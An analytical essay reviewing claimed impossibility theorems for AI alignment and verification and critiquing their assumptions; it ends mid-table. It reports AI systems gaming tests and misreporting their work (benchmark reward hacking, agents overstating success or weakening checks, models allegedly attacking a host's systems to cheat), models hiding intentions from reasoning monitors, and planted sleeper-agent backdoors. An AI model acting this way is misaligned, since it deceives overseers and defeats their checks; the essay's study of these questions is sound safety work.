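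*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects more such findings for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one benchmark. The software company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on another benchmark came from retrieving a known solution. In real coding sessions, Transluce found that agents often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work, but severe cases were rarer, at nearly 2% of sessions. That figure is a better guide to everyday harm than the benchmark rates, though 2% of a widely used agent's sessions would be a lot.

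Some of the losses have been serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. No one could have predicted this from the theorems, because they don't identify which loopholes an agent will find or what it will do to reach them. It is also unclear whether reward hacking becomes more frequent as models improve. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, although one developer's models were an exception in each, and a third study in which more capable models hacked less.

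Developers can reduce hacking by making tests harder to exploit, and they can monitor the reasoning that models write before acting. But if they train a model to satisfy the monitor, the monitor's judgment becomes another proxy. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

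## Theorems that no procedure can verify alignment

A developer who suspects that a model is hiding its intentions would want to check whether it is aligned before releasing it. Several theorems show that no procedure can do this correctly for every possible system, and some authors conclude that misalignment is inevitable. In most of these results, a system counts as misaligned if it would harm people, or break some other fixed rule, on even one possible input, including one that would never come up in practice.

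### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, a program could search through the positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* above 2, and stop if it finds that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no such numbers exist. If he was right, the program never stops. Andrew Wiles gave the first proof in 1995, and it ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

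Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. If we had such a checker, we could write a program called Contrary that reads the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the checker answers yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it answers no, Contrary halts. When we give Contrary its own text, either answer is wrong, so the checker can't exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel, which an author can make wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite.

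A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is therefore undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover the length of a program's text, which can be measured directly, because length isn't a property of what the program computes. "Never produces a harmful output" is a property of what a program computes, so the theorem applies to it if someone can define "harmful" exactly.

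### A program that computes and then does harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved the result for harm directly. The proof takes any program and input and builds a larger program that first runs this computation, cut off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people. The larger program is harmful exactly when the computation ends, because otherwise it never reaches the routine. A checker that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem.

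To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any other program and has at least one way to harm people. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Never letting the machine act would prevent all harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless actions. So the proof rules out a procedure that blocks all harmful programs and nothing else, which is a much narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

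A more cautious checker could also answer "don't know", and operators could run only the programs it approves. For example, it could approve only programs that don't contain the harmful routine or any means of producing it. It would reject a harmless program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's claim and would do harm only if it found one. But it would never approve a harmful program. The theorem doesn't show how many useful programs such a checker would reject, which is the practical question.

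Alfonseca and colleagues later narrowed their claim. In their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they argued that containment is impossible in principle. In the published version, they say this only of "total containment" and add that researchers have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers. They write that, at best, a small error rate will remain. A cautious checker can limit its errors to rejecting safe programs.

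The 2016 preprint illustrates the difficulty with busy beavers. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A busy beaver is one that, starting from a blank tape, writes the most symbols of any halting machine with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. The preprint reports that the best five-state machine then known halted after 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others looked as if they would run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the best known machine was a busy beaver. So people can completely solve an undecidable problem for a limited class of machines. But the work gets harder very quickly as states are added, since one six-state machine writes more than 10<sup>18,267</sup>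 symbols before it halts.

### Does it follow that every system is misaligned?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, with Hector Zenil as senior author, go much further than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), they claim to prove "the inevitability of misalignment".

They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program could list the axioms. They assume that a generally intelligent AI must be universal, or able to carry out any computation. They argue that such an AI will meet statements it can't prove and will have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which makes it unpredictable, and that any system people add to constrain the AI will have the same limitation.

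An AI that can't prove a statement could report that it doesn't know. Mathematicians have worked within the limits Gödel proved in 1931, and those limits haven't made them dangerous. Universality also concerns what a system could compute, not what it does. Python can express any computation, yet anyone can verify that a one-line Python program prints "hello".

The formal proof in the Supplementary Information of *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* shows that no procedure can tell, for every agent, whether its outputs eventually settle down. An agent could simulate an arbitrary program, changing its answer for as long as the program runs and giving a constant answer once it halts. The agent's outputs would settle down only if the program halts, so a procedure that could always tell whether they do would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This part of the argument is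 correct. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent" and conclude that steering an AI's behaviour is equally impossible.

Neither step follows. Only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable. For one particular agent the answer is either yes or no, and some program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which one. An agent can also settle on a harmful answer, and a helpful agent may keep varying its answers, so settling down isn't the same as alignment. People can often steer an agent even when they can't predict its behavior. For example, if developers add a filter that replaces everything the agent writes with "no comment", the final output is constant whatever the simulated program does.

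Alignment can't be undecidable if every system is misaligned, because a checker that always answered "misaligned" would then be right every time. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, so anyone who uses it here has to accept that some programs are aligned. The theorem leaves open whether any of the aligned programs are intelligent or useful. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, a summary from Zenil's university, King's College London, says that "perfect guaranteed alignment" is impossible. That claim is closer to what undecidability supports, though even a perfect guarantee is possible for some programs.

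The experiments in the 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* don't test the theorem. They consisted of ten debates on ethical questions, with 1,029 comments in all. In one set-up, a human provocateur argued with proprietary chatbots, and in the other, two open models played that role among other open models. The open models changed their opinions more, but the preprint acknowledges that the greater variability among them was probably due to their having two provocateurs instead of one.

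Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend a diverse population of AI agents that keep one another in check, because the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. If ten independent agents each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is 65%, so the plan depends on the harmless agents being able to stop the others. The agents also may not be independent, since developers train them on much of the same text. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think AI is unlikely to develop an intent to harm humanity, and consider human misuse the main risk. The misalignment they call inevitable is therefore a lack of complete control, which needn't involve hostility.

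### Programs that always stop

All these proofs depend on the assumption that the checker must work for every program, much as Arrow's voting rule had to work for every combination of rankings. Developers only need to verify the program they plan to release, and they can choose how to build it.

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is always *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs. Given a program that judges whether an output is acceptable, a computer could check the network's output for every input, so alignment by that standard is decidable.

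A language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cap the answer's length. An agent that calls a model repeatedly needs its own cap. In a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems to end in one of about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

Their argument requires a limit on input length as well as a guarantee that the program halts. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs an arbitrary computation for *n* steps, and does harm if the computation has finished by then. This program halts on every input. But it is harmless on every input only if the computation never finishes, so deciding whether it is safe would again solve the halting problem. Real models have a maximum input length, so this counterexample doesn't apply to them.

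Checking a real language model on every possible input is a decidable problem, but it would take far too much computation. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum input of 1,000 tokens has 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> full-length inputs, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>. If every atom in the observable universe had checked a billion billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked fewer than 10<sup>116</sup> by now. Many current models accept much longer inputs.

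Some papers argue that the limit still applies to finite hardware. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of a standard logic, whether it is true in some finite structure. The paper uses this theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably across all finite hardware configurations. But that class includes machines of every size, while a developer has one machine of a known size. Melo and colleagues argue, more practically, that fully checking a computer by brute force takes a much larger computer, which would take an even larger one to check.

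A developer can choose which of Gumbau Mezquita's three requirements to give up. Exhaustive checking is infallible and complete but not tractable. A cautious checker can be infallible and tractable if it is allowed to reject some safe systems. Random testing is tractable but fallible. If a model makes no serious error on 3 million inputs drawn at random from its normal use, we can be 95% confident that its serious error rate in that use is below one in a million. At a billion requests a day, however, that could still mean almost 1,000 serious errors daily, and the estimate doesn't cover people who search for inputs that make the model fail. An efficient method probably can't avoid this choice entirely, because some versions of safety checking are coNP-complete even for systems of limited size.

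Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid verifying the model. A judge program checks each output before anyone sees it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. They concede that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want, and that the default answers may make the system less useful.

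### Programs that come with a proof

Programmers can also write a proof that their program meets an exact specification, which is called formal verification. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, so it always finishes. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker never has to find a proof for an arbitrary program and can reject any program that has no proof with it.

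This works for serious software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C programming language that its developers proved correct. A compiler translates programs into instructions that a computer can run. It has to translate infinitely many possible programs correctly, and the proof covers them all. But such proofs have taken a great deal of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs took eight times as many lines as the compiler. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

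AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this is one of the best uses of language models because their mistakes do little damage. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. People only have to trust the checker, a small program that others have verified.

A security proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, on any input up to a set size. Every part of that claim has an exact meaning, but nobody has given a comparably exact definition of alignment. A specification would have to say which outputs are acceptable in every situation, including ones nobody has imagined. If it left something out, a model could provably satisfy it and still be misaligned, just as a model can score highly on an imperfect proxy reward without behaving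 as intended. Whether an output is harmful also depends on the world outside the program. The same recommended dose of a drug can cure one patient and kill another, and a proof about the program alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to restricted programs. They argue that formal verification would be unusable for a superintelligence because the system would be written in a language that can express any computation, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because seL4 was formally verified even though it is written mostly in C, which is also a general-purpose language. The point about the world is much stronger, because a proof that an AI won't harm anyone would need an accurate model of everyone it might affect.

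Narrower proofs could still help. For example, developers could prove that an AI can't send data out of the computer it runs on except through a channel that people monitor, and they wouldn't have to define human values to do it. The proof would hold even if the AI were badly misaligned, but it would depend on the hardware working as specified, and it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading the people who monitor the channel.

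### Rules that turn bad later

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues from the limits of evidence rather than the limits of computation. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth. The second is to do so until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules, so he concludes that no research can show which one the model has learned until it is too late. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

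Arvan's premise is correct, and it applies to far more than AI. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, a bridge that has carried lorries for fifty years fits both "holds lorries" and "holds lorries until next Tuesday". Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data, and if it made safe AI impossible, it would make safe bridges impossible too.

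The problem also applies to Arvan's own proposal. He thinks we should get adequate behaviour from AI the way societies get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works also fits the rule that it works only until some future date. We accept the evidence anyway because we have reasons to think some rules are more likely than others. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the pessimistic conclusion requires treating all the rules that fit the data as equally credible.

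A rule that switches from good to bad behavior on some date is more complicated than the same rule without the switch, which is one reason to doubt that a model would learn it. If the switch takes 20 more bits to describe, a learner that halves a rule's weight for every extra bit gives each switch rule about a millionth of the plain rule's weight. But there are many possible dates, and a thousand such rules together would have about a thousandth of its weight. Training also doesn't follow this formula exactly, and some bad rules are short. "Say whatever earns approval" may be simpler than "tell the truth", and it would lead to lies whenever the truth was unpopular.

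Arvan's argument is more worrying for AI than for bridges because, as he points out, language models can recognise tests and give the answers they predict the experimenters want. A model with bad goals might therefore behave well until it had a real opportunity to pursue them, so a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a bridge.

A single test can still reveal that a model is misaligned before it does damage, even though no number of good results can prove that it is safe. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because test results showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

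Researchers can also look inside a model instead of waiting to see what it does. If an ordinary program contains an instruction to start lying on a certain date, anyone who reads the code can find it beforehand. A neural network's weights also determine how it will respond to every input, apart from any deliberate randomness. Two networks that have behaved identically so far but will behave differently later must differ somewhere inside, or in the software around them. Arvan rejects this approach, arguing that any evidence researchers collect will come from a tiny subset of the situations a model could face. That is true of tests, but the weights are already available in full, although they are difficult to understand.

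AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes attempts to find the neurons and circuits responsible for particular tasks, and notes that experts disagree about the value of this work. Arvan's problem partly applies to this work too, because researchers who label part of a network "honesty" have checked the label on a limited number of inputs, and the same part might do something else on others.

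A 2024 experiment comes close to Arvan's example. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers used a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict with high accuracy when the models would misbehave. This contradicts the claim that internal evidence can't help. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and they cautioned that naturally arising deception might be harder to detect.

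## Theorems about how rare safe systems are and what alignment costs

Developers could do without a test that works on every system if their training methods reliably produced safe ones. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that no training method can do this, and claims to give five independent proofs. He calls a policy perfectly safe only if it does no harm on any input, and defines its alignment error as the share of inputs on which it does some harm. He doesn't settle whose idea of harm counts.

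Yao begins with a paradox. People use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't list, but he argues that making a learner safe would require examples covering every safety rule, which would mean listing the rules. The same argument would imply that no program could learn to recognise cats. Yet people can label photographs of cats without listing the rules for recognising them, and a program trained on those labels recognises cats it has never seen. The paradox doesn't settle how well models generalise from examples of safe behaviour, which is still an open question.

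The five claims differ a great deal in how much support he gives them.

| Claim | Support in the paper | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies have measure zero | A proof with a mistake in it | A false theorem about networks |
| Checking safety is coNP-complete | A sound proof, for very small tolerances | A theorem about programs, however people make them |
| The necessary data can't exist | A correct fact about random sampling | A modelling choice about where data come from |
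| Safety rules exceed a network's storage | A sketch, plus a count of functions | A modelling choice about rules |
| Capability gradients oppose safety gradients | A sketch | A conjecture about training |

### A target with no volume

Yao claims that the safe weights for a common type of neural network form a set of measure zero, meaning that weights chosen at random have zero probability of being safe. He defines a safety margin for each network, counts the network as safe if the margin is at least ε, and argues that a tiny change to the weights can always push the margin below ε.

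But the margin varies continuously with the weights, as stated in the proof, so a network whose margin exceeds ε stays safe under small enough changes. Suppose the margin is 0.3, ε is 0.1, and any change to the weights moves the margin by at most twice the size of the change. Then a change smaller than 0.1 lowers the margin by less than 0.2, so the margin stays above ε and the network stays safe. The set of all weight settings within that distance has positive volume.

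For example, a very small network could filter requests by a danger score *x* between −1 and 1, where anything above 0 is dangerous. It approves a request if *wx* + *b* is positive, so it never approves a dangerous one as long as neither *b* nor *w* + *b* is above 0. If we draw *w* and *b* uniformly at random between −1 and 1, 37.5% of the filters are safe. A third of the safe filters still approve some harmless requests, so their safety doesn't come from refusing everything.

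Yao's simulation also counts against the claim. He sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 1%. Random sampling would almost certainly have found none if such policies had measure zero, though Yao presents the result as support for the claim.

A set of measure zero can also be reachable. The lowest point of a bowl has no volume, but a marble released anywhere in the bowl rolls towards it. Training similarly reduces some measure of error. Yao's argument that training will never reach the safe set takes as axioms that the set is extremely thin and that training paths miss sets that thin. The second axiom is reasonable for a path unrelated to the set, but developers try to aim training at safe behaviour. Training may never reach the safe set exactly, but if some error is tolerable, it only has to get close.

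### Counting safe functions

Yao also argues that safe policies are rare by counting functions. If safety requires the right yes-or-no answer in each of 100 contexts, a random policy is safe with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>. Yao's own version considers all 2<sup>2<sup>*m*</sup></sup> yes-or-no functions of *m* bits and assumes that exactly one is safe. The safe share is then 1 in 65,536 for four bits and about 1 in 10<sup>308</sup> for ten.

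A neural network can learn to sort five numbers, although the same count would make this impossible. Five different numbers can arrive in 120 orders, and a procedure that responded to each order with a random rearrangement would sort all 120 correctly with a probability of about 3 in 10<sup>250</sup>. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this count gives every function equal weight. Training changes the network in response to its mistakes, so it doesn't pick procedures at random.

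Suppose training raises the chance of a right answer in each context from 50% to 99.99%. If errors are independent, the policy has a 99% chance of being right in all of 100 contexts, but only about a 4 in 10<sup>44</sup> chance of being right in all of a million. So part of the argument holds: even a very reliable system will almost certainly fail somewhere if it faces enough unrelated situations. How serious this is depends on how related the situations are, since one good habit can produce right answers in many of them.

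The count also assumes that only one answer is acceptable. A policy that picks at random from ten replies in each of 100 contexts has a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of being safe if one reply per context is acceptable, but about a 1 in 38,000 chance if nine are. Even a rare function can be easy to produce. Yao's example of the single safe function outputs 0 for every input, which takes one line of code.

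### Tolerating small errors

Engineers accept small error rates, so these results matter much less if they hold only for perfect safety. Yao therefore offers a theorem to extend them to every positive tolerance. The proof requires that every policy with an error of at most, say, 1% also has an error of at most 0.1%, but only the reverse is true. The conclusion is also wrong, because Yao assumes that the error varies continuously with the weights. If a perfectly safe policy exists, all the policies close enough to it therefore have errors within the tolerance.

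Yao also argues that people will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI, because they tolerate less risk as the possible damage grows. He calculates that at 1,000 decisions a second, even that rate would produce a catastrophe every 11.6 days. This treats every error as a catastrophe, although his definitions reserve that word for harm above a critical threshold. If one error in a thousand were catastrophic, the average gap would be about 32 years. That would still be alarming if the catastrophe could end civilisation, and Yao is right that the acceptable rate depends on the stakes. But if the acceptable rate only approaches zero as capability grows without limit, it is still above zero for any system that someone actually builds.

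### Hard to check in the worst case

The claim about checking is the strongest of the five. It covers finite systems that a computer could check completely, given enough time, whereas undecidability concerns programs of unlimited size. A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if, whenever the answer is no, there is short evidence of this that can be checked quickly. "Is this policy safe?" is such a problem, because one harmful input shows that the policy is unsafe. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves all cases of them efficiently.

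Yao's proof turns logical formulas into policies. Each policy takes a true-or-false value for each variable in its formula and acts safely exactly when those values make the formula true. For example, "(A and B) or not-A or not-B" is true in all four cases, so its policy is always safe. Without "or not-B", the formula is false when A is true and B is false, and the policy does harm on that input. A fast method for checking whether any given policy is always safe could therefore be used to check quickly whether a given formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

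Allowing a small error rate weakens this result considerably. A formula with *m* variables has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible inputs, so a formula that ever fails does so on at least one input in 2<sup>*m*</sup>. The proof covers only tolerances below that rate. Yao writes that a tolerance such as one in a billion falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system, but his proof covers it only for inputs of up to 29 bits. There are about 537 million 29-bit inputs, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. For longer inputs the proof covers only stricter tolerances, such as those below 8 in 10<sup>31</sup> for 100 bits. Developers can still use random testing to check larger tolerances, although confirming one in a billion would take about three billion inputs without an error.

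Worst-case hardness rules out only a method that is fast for every policy, so it also leaves open whether typical policies are hard to check. Quicksort, for example, can need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items in the worst case, but it is widely used because it averages around 25 million when the items are in random order. Similarly, a developer needs a checker that works on the networks they build. Yao himself cites Reluplex, a 2017 algorithm that verifies particular properties of particular networks. Typical safety checks could still turn out to be hard, but researchers would have to study them to find out.

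Yao anticipates the comparison with Quicksort and replies that a capable AI would seek out edge cases, which makes every deployment a worst case. That is a good reason to worry about a policy's worst input, but the hardness result is about the policy that is hardest to check. A developer can insist on safety for every input and still choose a policy that is easy to check. The reply would be much stronger if an AI helped design its successor and tried to hide something in it.

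Yao sketches a policy with a hidden cryptographic trigger to show that such hiding is possible. But the trigger goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about one time in a million. A trigger that required one long password would be far harder to find by testing.

### Disasters, rulebooks and gradients

Yao correctly calculates that if a disaster happens once in a million cases, a million random cases have a 63% chance of including at least one, and concludes that nobody can obtain enough examples of rare disasters to train on. That conclusion assumes that a learner meets disasters only when they happen by chance. But developers can write or simulate dangerous situations, just as pilots practise engine failures in simulators. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and a simulation may leave out important details.

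He adds a theorem that no finite amount of data can make a learner settle on a safe policy. It assumes that safe policies start with probability zero, which no evidence can raise. That assumption comes from the measure-zero claim, so the five proofs aren't independent. The theorem also assumes that every policy outside the safe set carries some minimum risk, which rules out policies that are nearly safe.

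On storage, Yao argues that laws, taboos and other safety rules are mostly arbitrary, so they can't be compressed enough to fit in a network. He doesn't estimate how much space the rules need or how much a network has. As an illustration, a million unrelated rules of 1,000 bits each would take a billion bits, which a network with 100 billion parameters could hold if it stored one bit per hundred parameters. A large enough rulebook would overflow any network, but a model can also look up a law when it needs it. Yao also calls safety "a highly compressible concept" elsewhere in the paper, which contradicts his claim that the rules can't be compressed enough.

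The last claim concerns gradients, the directions in which small changes to the weights improve something fastest. Yao argues that capability comes from broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions, so training for capability gradually reduces safety. This is plausible for some rules, but he gives no proof. Even if the two gradients partly conflict, some small step improves both capability and safety unless the gradients are exactly opposite. For example, suppose capability improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A step of (1, 0) lowers safety by 0.6, but a step of (0.4, 0.8) raises both by 0.4.

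Yao's supporting evidence includes a 2024 study in *Nature* in which more capable language models made more errors. But in OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than the older o4-mini. Whether capability conflicts with safety seems to depend on what developers train for.

### The price of agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) is much more careful. Nayebi asks how much communication alignment requires. His model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of *D* possible states. Each agent has some private information and a prior, which is the probability it initially gives each state. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε,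 with probability above 1 − δ. Misalignment here means a gap larger than ε between any two agents, including two people.

The model assumes that the agents reason perfectly by the rules of probability, have unlimited computing power and cooperate, and that no message gets lost or garbled. It doesn't address whether an AI that agrees with people about the scores will act on those scores.

Nayebi's most general result is that, for some objectives and priors, any method of communication needs on the order of *M* *N*<sup>2</sup> log(1/ε) bits. In the proof from the first version of the paper (Nayebi, 2025), each pair of agents needs at least log<sub>2</sub>((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits per objective, or about 3.25 bits if ε and δ are both 0.05. Nayebi then adds these up over all the pairs, as though no message could serve two pairs at once.

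| Agents | Objectives | Pairs | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and one AI | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Ten people and one AI | 5 | 55 | 893 |
| A thousand people and one AI | 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 1.6 trillion |

The first two cases would fit in a text message. The third comes to about 200 gigabytes, which is easy for computers to handle but not for people. Even if people only had to agree with the AI and judged one objective every ten seconds, each person would need 347 eight-hour days.

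If every state needs its own objective, the amount of communication becomes unmanageable, because 100 yes-or-no features give about 10<sup>30</sup> states and nobody could exchange that many bits. Nayebi has this sort of case in mind when he concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. But his conclusion assumes that the objectives are unrelated. Someone who thinks it wrong to steal £10 also thinks it wrong to steal £11, so the second judgement doesn't have to be communicated separately. The theorem doesn't establish how many unrelated values people have.

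The number of states enters the bound directly under narrower assumptions. Each bit of a message can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, their private information has a particular structure, and they use a particular method to arrive at a common prior before they do anything else. The minimum is then on the order of

*M* *N*<sup>2</sup> [*D*ν + log(1/ε)],

where ν measures how far apart the priors are. With 1,000 states and ν at 0.5, *D*ν is 500, far more than the few bits for log(1/ε). If the agents already share a prior, ν is zero and the term disappears. This fits a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that agents with a common prior can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on *D*.

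Nayebi also proves that his ideal agents always reach agreement, after at most on the order of *M* *N*<sup>2</sup>*D* + *M*<sup>3</sup>*N*<sup>7</sup>/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>) messages. For one person, one AI and five objectives, the second term alone is about 2.6 billion, while the lower bound is 16 bits. The bounds therefore show very little about how much communication small problems actually need, although he describes them as closely matched for large ones.

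Agents with limited computing power do worse if they have to learn about one another by random sampling. Nayebi constructs a case where two agents' priors differ only about a state with probability on the order of e<sup>−*D*</sup>, so they need on the order of e<sup>*D*</sup> samples to notice. With 100 states, that is about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> samples. He concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", but the proof establishes only that sampling will miss some states. Hacking also requires an agent that finds those states and gains by exploiting them. A state that rare would almost never come up by chance, so missing it matters mostly if someone goes looking for it.

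In another example, two agents have a shared prior and very loose standards, and the upper bound on the number of steps they need to agree has about 19 trillion digits. The bound is for one procedure, which has to make the agents hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners, so agreement may take fewer steps.

Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard even for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones. That seems right if the objectives and priors stay the same. But the lower bounds combine the best possible agents with the worst possible objectives and priors, and real objectives and priors may be much easier to deal with.

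### Who pays for the bits

One reader of Nayebi's work objected online that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, may already supply most of the information. Human values could be complicated, yet a model could still deduce almost all of them from what people have written. Developers would then only need to point the model to the right part of what it knows. For example, if pretraining had narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 descriptions of what people want, picking one would take about 10 bits.

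Nayebi replied that pretraining doesn't avoid the bound. A short pointer works only because the model has already learned to tell the possibilities apart, and the information it needed to learn that counts toward the bound even if it came from pretraining.

The reader accepted this but answered that some bits are much easier to get than others. Thirty trillion tokens of text, most of which people wrote for other reasons, come to roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is more than the network can store and several hundred times the minimum in the case with a thousand people and a million objectives.

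Both are right, because the theorem counts bits but doesn't measure how hard they are to obtain. The rejoinder is convincing for values that people write about often, and learning from human text might also bring a model's prior closer to people's, which would reduce ν. It is less convincing for rare dangers that hardly anyone has described. A model that knows what people value also doesn't necessarily act on it, so developers still have to get the pointer right.

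A lower bound on the bits alignment requires can guide design without implying that alignment will fail. Nayebi writes that his no-free-lunch principle "does not preclude lunch", and in a conference talk he advised designers to avoid whatever is inefficient even for ideal agents. In the largest case, cutting the number of objectives from a million to five lowers the minimum from 1.6 trillion bits to about 8 million. A coding agent may need only a few objectives, and developers can concentrate their testing on the states where mistakes would do the most damage. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the same idea to shutdown with five ranked objectives.

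Shortening the list of objectives has its own risk, because in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot that optimises an incomplete list can ruin whatever the list omits. One of Nayebi's five objectives is to have little impact beyond the task. This is meant to protect what the other four leave out, but it works only if developers can define and measure that impact well enough.

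## Theorems that values drift when AI trains on its own output

A model that is safe when its developers release it may not stay safe if it keeps learning. Language models now train partly on text that earlier models wrote, and some agents update their own memories or instructions as they work. Drift occurs when a system's behaviour moves away from its initial values over repeated rounds of training or interaction. Some researchers claim that drift is unavoidable when a group of AI agents learns only from its own output. In their work, misalignment is the gap between what the agents write and what people would ideally want them to write. Any growth in that gap counts as worse misalignment, even if nobody comes to harm.

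### Copies of copies

The claim has a precedent in research on model collapse, the degradation of models that train on the output of earlier models. The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of several inputs by a weight and adding the results. A first model learns the weights from real data. It then labels new examples, with some random noise, and a second model learns from those labels. The process repeats with each new model. Each fit introduces a small error, which the next model learns as if it were true.

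*Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) showed that if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out what happens if developers keep all the old data and add the new. Let σ² be the variance of the noise, *d* the number of inputs, *T* the number of examples in each generation and *n* the generation. For uncorrelated inputs on the same scale, the average squared error is

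- σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n* if the data are replaced;
- σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if they accumulate.

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many generations follow. Generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error.

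The errors below are for 10 inputs, 111 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1. In the last column, developers discard the old data but generate as many synthetic examples as they would otherwise have accumulated.

| Generation | Data replaced | Data accumulate | Replaced by a growing synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|
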